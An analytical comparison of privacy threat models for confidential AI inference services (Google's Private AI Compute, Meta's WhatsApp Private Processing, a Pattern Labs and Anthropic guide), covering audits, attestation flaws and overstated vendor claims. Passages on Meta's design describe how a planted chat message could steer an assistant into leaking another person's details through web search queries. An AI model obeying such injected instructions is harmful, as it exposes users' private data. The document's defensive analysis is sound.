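| | Private AI Compute | Private Processing | Pattern Labs and Anthropic |
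|---|---|---|---|
| Adversaries | Insiders, alone or together, and attackers who exploit flaws; also accidental leaks | Insiders, suppliers, and users who target other users | Anyone who controls the machines and networks outside the TEE, including the other parties to the service |
| Exclusions | No explicit list | Collusion with hardware vendors | Training, other handling of the model outside inference, and links between AI chips |
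| Actions | No mention of tool calls or prompt injection | Prompt injection, which Meta considers harmless because features share no data | Tools appear only as a source of data |

#### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its Gemini models for phone features such as Magic Cue's timely suggestions. The phone opens an encrypted session with a front-end server inside an AMD TEE. Other protected servers pass the request to TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Relays at Cloudflare and Fastly hide the phone's network address from Google.

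Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the system. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) reports that ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review and recorded 11 findings, three of medium risk and the rest lower. The review did not cover AMD's TEE platform or the phone apps.

The audit's most useful finding concerns Google itself as an adversary. The phone trusts a public key in its own software. A Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key and uses it only for a server that presents a valid token. Borg Prime, the system that schedules work across Google's network, issues the token after checking the server's attestation. A single dishonest administrator cannot get around this chain, but Google as a company could, by having Borg Prime issue a false token to an altered server that copies users' data elsewhere.

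Anderson and colleagues therefore conclude that Google has tightly limited the risk of exposure "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". They consider this exception unavoidable because Google also designs the chips that must process the data in readable form. In a boundary statement, the guarantee against a rogue administrator rests on hardware and software checks, while the one against Google rests on contract. Google's announcement, *Private AI Compute* (Yagnik, 2025), promised that nobody but the user could access the data, "not even Google", which covers both cases with a single claim.

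The audit also covered more than 370 connections that the servers could open to other Google services. The consultants checked them only lightly, and Google acknowledged that a malicious program could ignore the rules for these connections. The rules protect against accidental leaks, so the right label is "software checks" against a careless programmer and "none" against hostile code.

Yagnik also wrote that the service helps people "take action", but Google's 2025 brief doesn't include an adversary who plants text for the model to read. A threat model for an assistant that sends messages or makes bookings still has to cover that adversary.

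Until September 2026, the service kept nothing between tasks. Google then revised the design with Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026). Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) explains that each user's context will stay in encrypted storage, with the keys only on the user's devices, and that a TEE will decrypt it only while handling a request.

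Google also published an updated brief, a public record of its server software and the results of another independent audit. Trail of Bits lists a September 2026 review of the service. According to Help Net Security, devices will be able to verify the software before they send personal data. If phones enforce that check themselves, it will be harder for Google to alter a server secretly, and the guarantee against Google will no longer depend on contract alone. But stored memory adds an asset that lasts for years, so the old row for a stateless server no longer applies.

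#### Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp

Private Processing runs WhatsApp's message summaries and Incognito Chat. An orchestrator inside an AMD confidential virtual machine combines the work of several models, which run on NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The servers keep nothing, so the phone resends the conversation history with every request.

The phone checks the attestation itself, against an AMD root key in the WhatsApp app, and accepts only software that Cloudflare has recorded in a log. This gives users a check on Meta as a company, whereas Google's 2025 design gave them no such check on Google. However, Meta logs fingerprints of its models and system prompts but keeps their contents private, so researchers can tell that a prompt has changed but cannot read the new one.

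Meta updated its paper in March and October 2026. In the current version, Meta puts collusion with hardware vendors out of scope because it says nobody could defeat the attestation without such collusion. But Shen and Qin forged AMD attestation reports in 2026 without a vendor's help, though on an older generation of processor. Meta also logs which processors it has authorised, which should stop an outsider from impersonating a server with another machine but does not stop an insider from attacking an authorised one.

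Meta includes physical attacks in its threat model, which makes it more ambitious than AMD's own. One of Meta's defences is to encrypt memory so that the chips "cannot be inspected". The interposer attacks of 2025 contradict this, and Meta concedes in the same paper that the H100's own memory and the links between its GPUs are unencrypted. The ACLU, the American civil liberties group, considers a Meta insider the most concerning attacker with access to the hardware. The protection against that insider is labelled "contract", and the relay and anonymous credentials make it harder to single out one user.

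Outside reviews have improved the system. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) covers an assessment of message summaries that began in January 2025. Trail of Bits later found 28 issues, including eight of high severity. Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 and partly fixed four, and gave reasons for leaving eight minor ones unfixed.

Two of the serious flaws show why a boundary statement needs an evidence column. Meta's servers loaded some settings after the hardware took its measurement, so an insider could have used a setting to load malicious code without changing the attestation. The attestation also lacked a nonce, so an attacker who had once taken a TEE's keys could have posed as a Meta server indefinitely. Labelling those rows from the design alone would have wrongly marked both as "hardware".

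Meta's paper contradicts itself on prompt injection. In the threat table, Meta dismisses the danger on the grounds that features built on Private Processing share no data with anyone else. But in a later section, Meta says a model can write a web search query from the user's prompt and the conversation. The query then leaves the TEE in plaintext, passes through Meta's ordinary servers and goes to a search company.

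Meta gives prompt injection as one reason for limiting each prompt to five short searches, so its engineers evidently know the route exists. Users can also read each query and turn search off. Meta says it keeps queries separate from users' identities and that the model and its prompts minimise the information in each query. Outsiders cannot inspect that model or those prompts, so the host has to take the claim about minimisation largely on trust.

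The route may soon matter more, because Meta plans a feature called Side Chat that will read a WhatsApp conversation to help with it, according to Help Net Security's *WhatsApp adds Incognito Chat for private Meta AI conversations* (2026). If Side Chat can also search the web, a message from any participant could contain instructions for the assistant to put someone else's words into a query. Five queries would be enough to leak a phone number, an address or a diagnosis.

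#### The Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper

In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend, a general-purpose program inside a TEE loads an encrypted model. The program gets the decryption key after attestation, receives the user's encrypted prompt and returns an encrypted answer. The model's owner, the user and the hosting company each treat the other two as adversaries. Attackers may control every machine and network outside the TEE.

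With an adversary that strong, the build process becomes part of the threat model. If the model's owner alone compiles the TEE program, users cannot tell whether the compiled version matches the code they reviewed. The paper recommends a build that others can reproduce exactly, a comparison of the compiled program with its source, or a program that a trusted third party has already checked.

The guide from Pattern Labs and Anthropic states what it excludes, including the security of connections between AI chips. This exclusion matters for large models, which often run on several chips at once. A provider that follows the guide has to cover those connections separately.

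The paper doesn't discuss tool calls. It mentions the Model Context Protocol once, as a source of data that a model might read or produce. Its central rule is that the TEE program must do nothing with private data beyond what inference strictly requires. An assistant can write a summary under that rule, but it can't book a restaurant table, because inference doesn't require sending the user's name to the restaurant. A designer who builds an assistant on this plan has to replace the rule with a list of permitted data releases.

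The closest advice concerns the list of outside services that a TEE program may contact. Pattern Labs and Anthropic classify an overly permissive list as a security risk, and every new tool makes the list longer. Their threat model is sound for inference, the only use named in its title. A vendor that cited it as evidence that an agent is safe would be overstating its scope. Forough and colleagues similarly think that evidence from confidential inference applies only partly to memory, actions and cooperation between agents.

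### Signs of an overstated claim

Press reports can repeat a company's broadest wording without its conditions. Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026), for example, reported Meta's statement that nobody, including Meta, could see these chats. The table pairs that claim and others with wording the evidence supports.

| Sign | Published claim | Corrected wording |
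|---|---|---|
| The claim covers every possible adversary | Incognito chats are "invisible to anyone" | Meta's staff cannot read your chat inside the TEE if the hardware and software work as designed. Meta and a search company can read any web query. |
| The company and its employees count as one adversary | "Not even Google" can access the data | In the design audited in 2025, no single Google employee can read your data, but Google as a company could change the system to do so. |
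| The cloud sounds equivalent to the phone | The service has the "same security and privacy assurances" as on-device processing | Your data leaves the phone, and you then rely on Google's chips, software and staff controls as well. |
| A fact about the server becomes a claim about the feature | Prompt injection exposes nothing to outsiders | Hidden instructions could influence web searches, which can carry up to 500 characters per prompt out of the TEE. |
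| A safeguard sounds unbreakable | Encrypted memory "cannot be inspected" | Encryption makes the memory harder to read, but someone with physical access and the right equipment may succeed. |
| An audit appears without its scope | An auditor "validated" the system's design | NCC Group reviewed selected parts in 2025, excluding AMD's TEE platform and the phone apps, and reported 11 issues. |

Google's 2025 brief states that no user data leaves the protected environment without "explicit user intent or action". When a user asks for a summary, the request itself shows the intent. A request to organise a dinner shows that the host wants a table, but the host has not decided whether the restaurant should learn about Mike's allergy, and a stranger's invitation may have added a recipient. A provider could instead promise that data leaves only in calls whose recipient and exact contents the user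 has confirmed, but it would have to build that confirmation step before it could truthfully make the promise.
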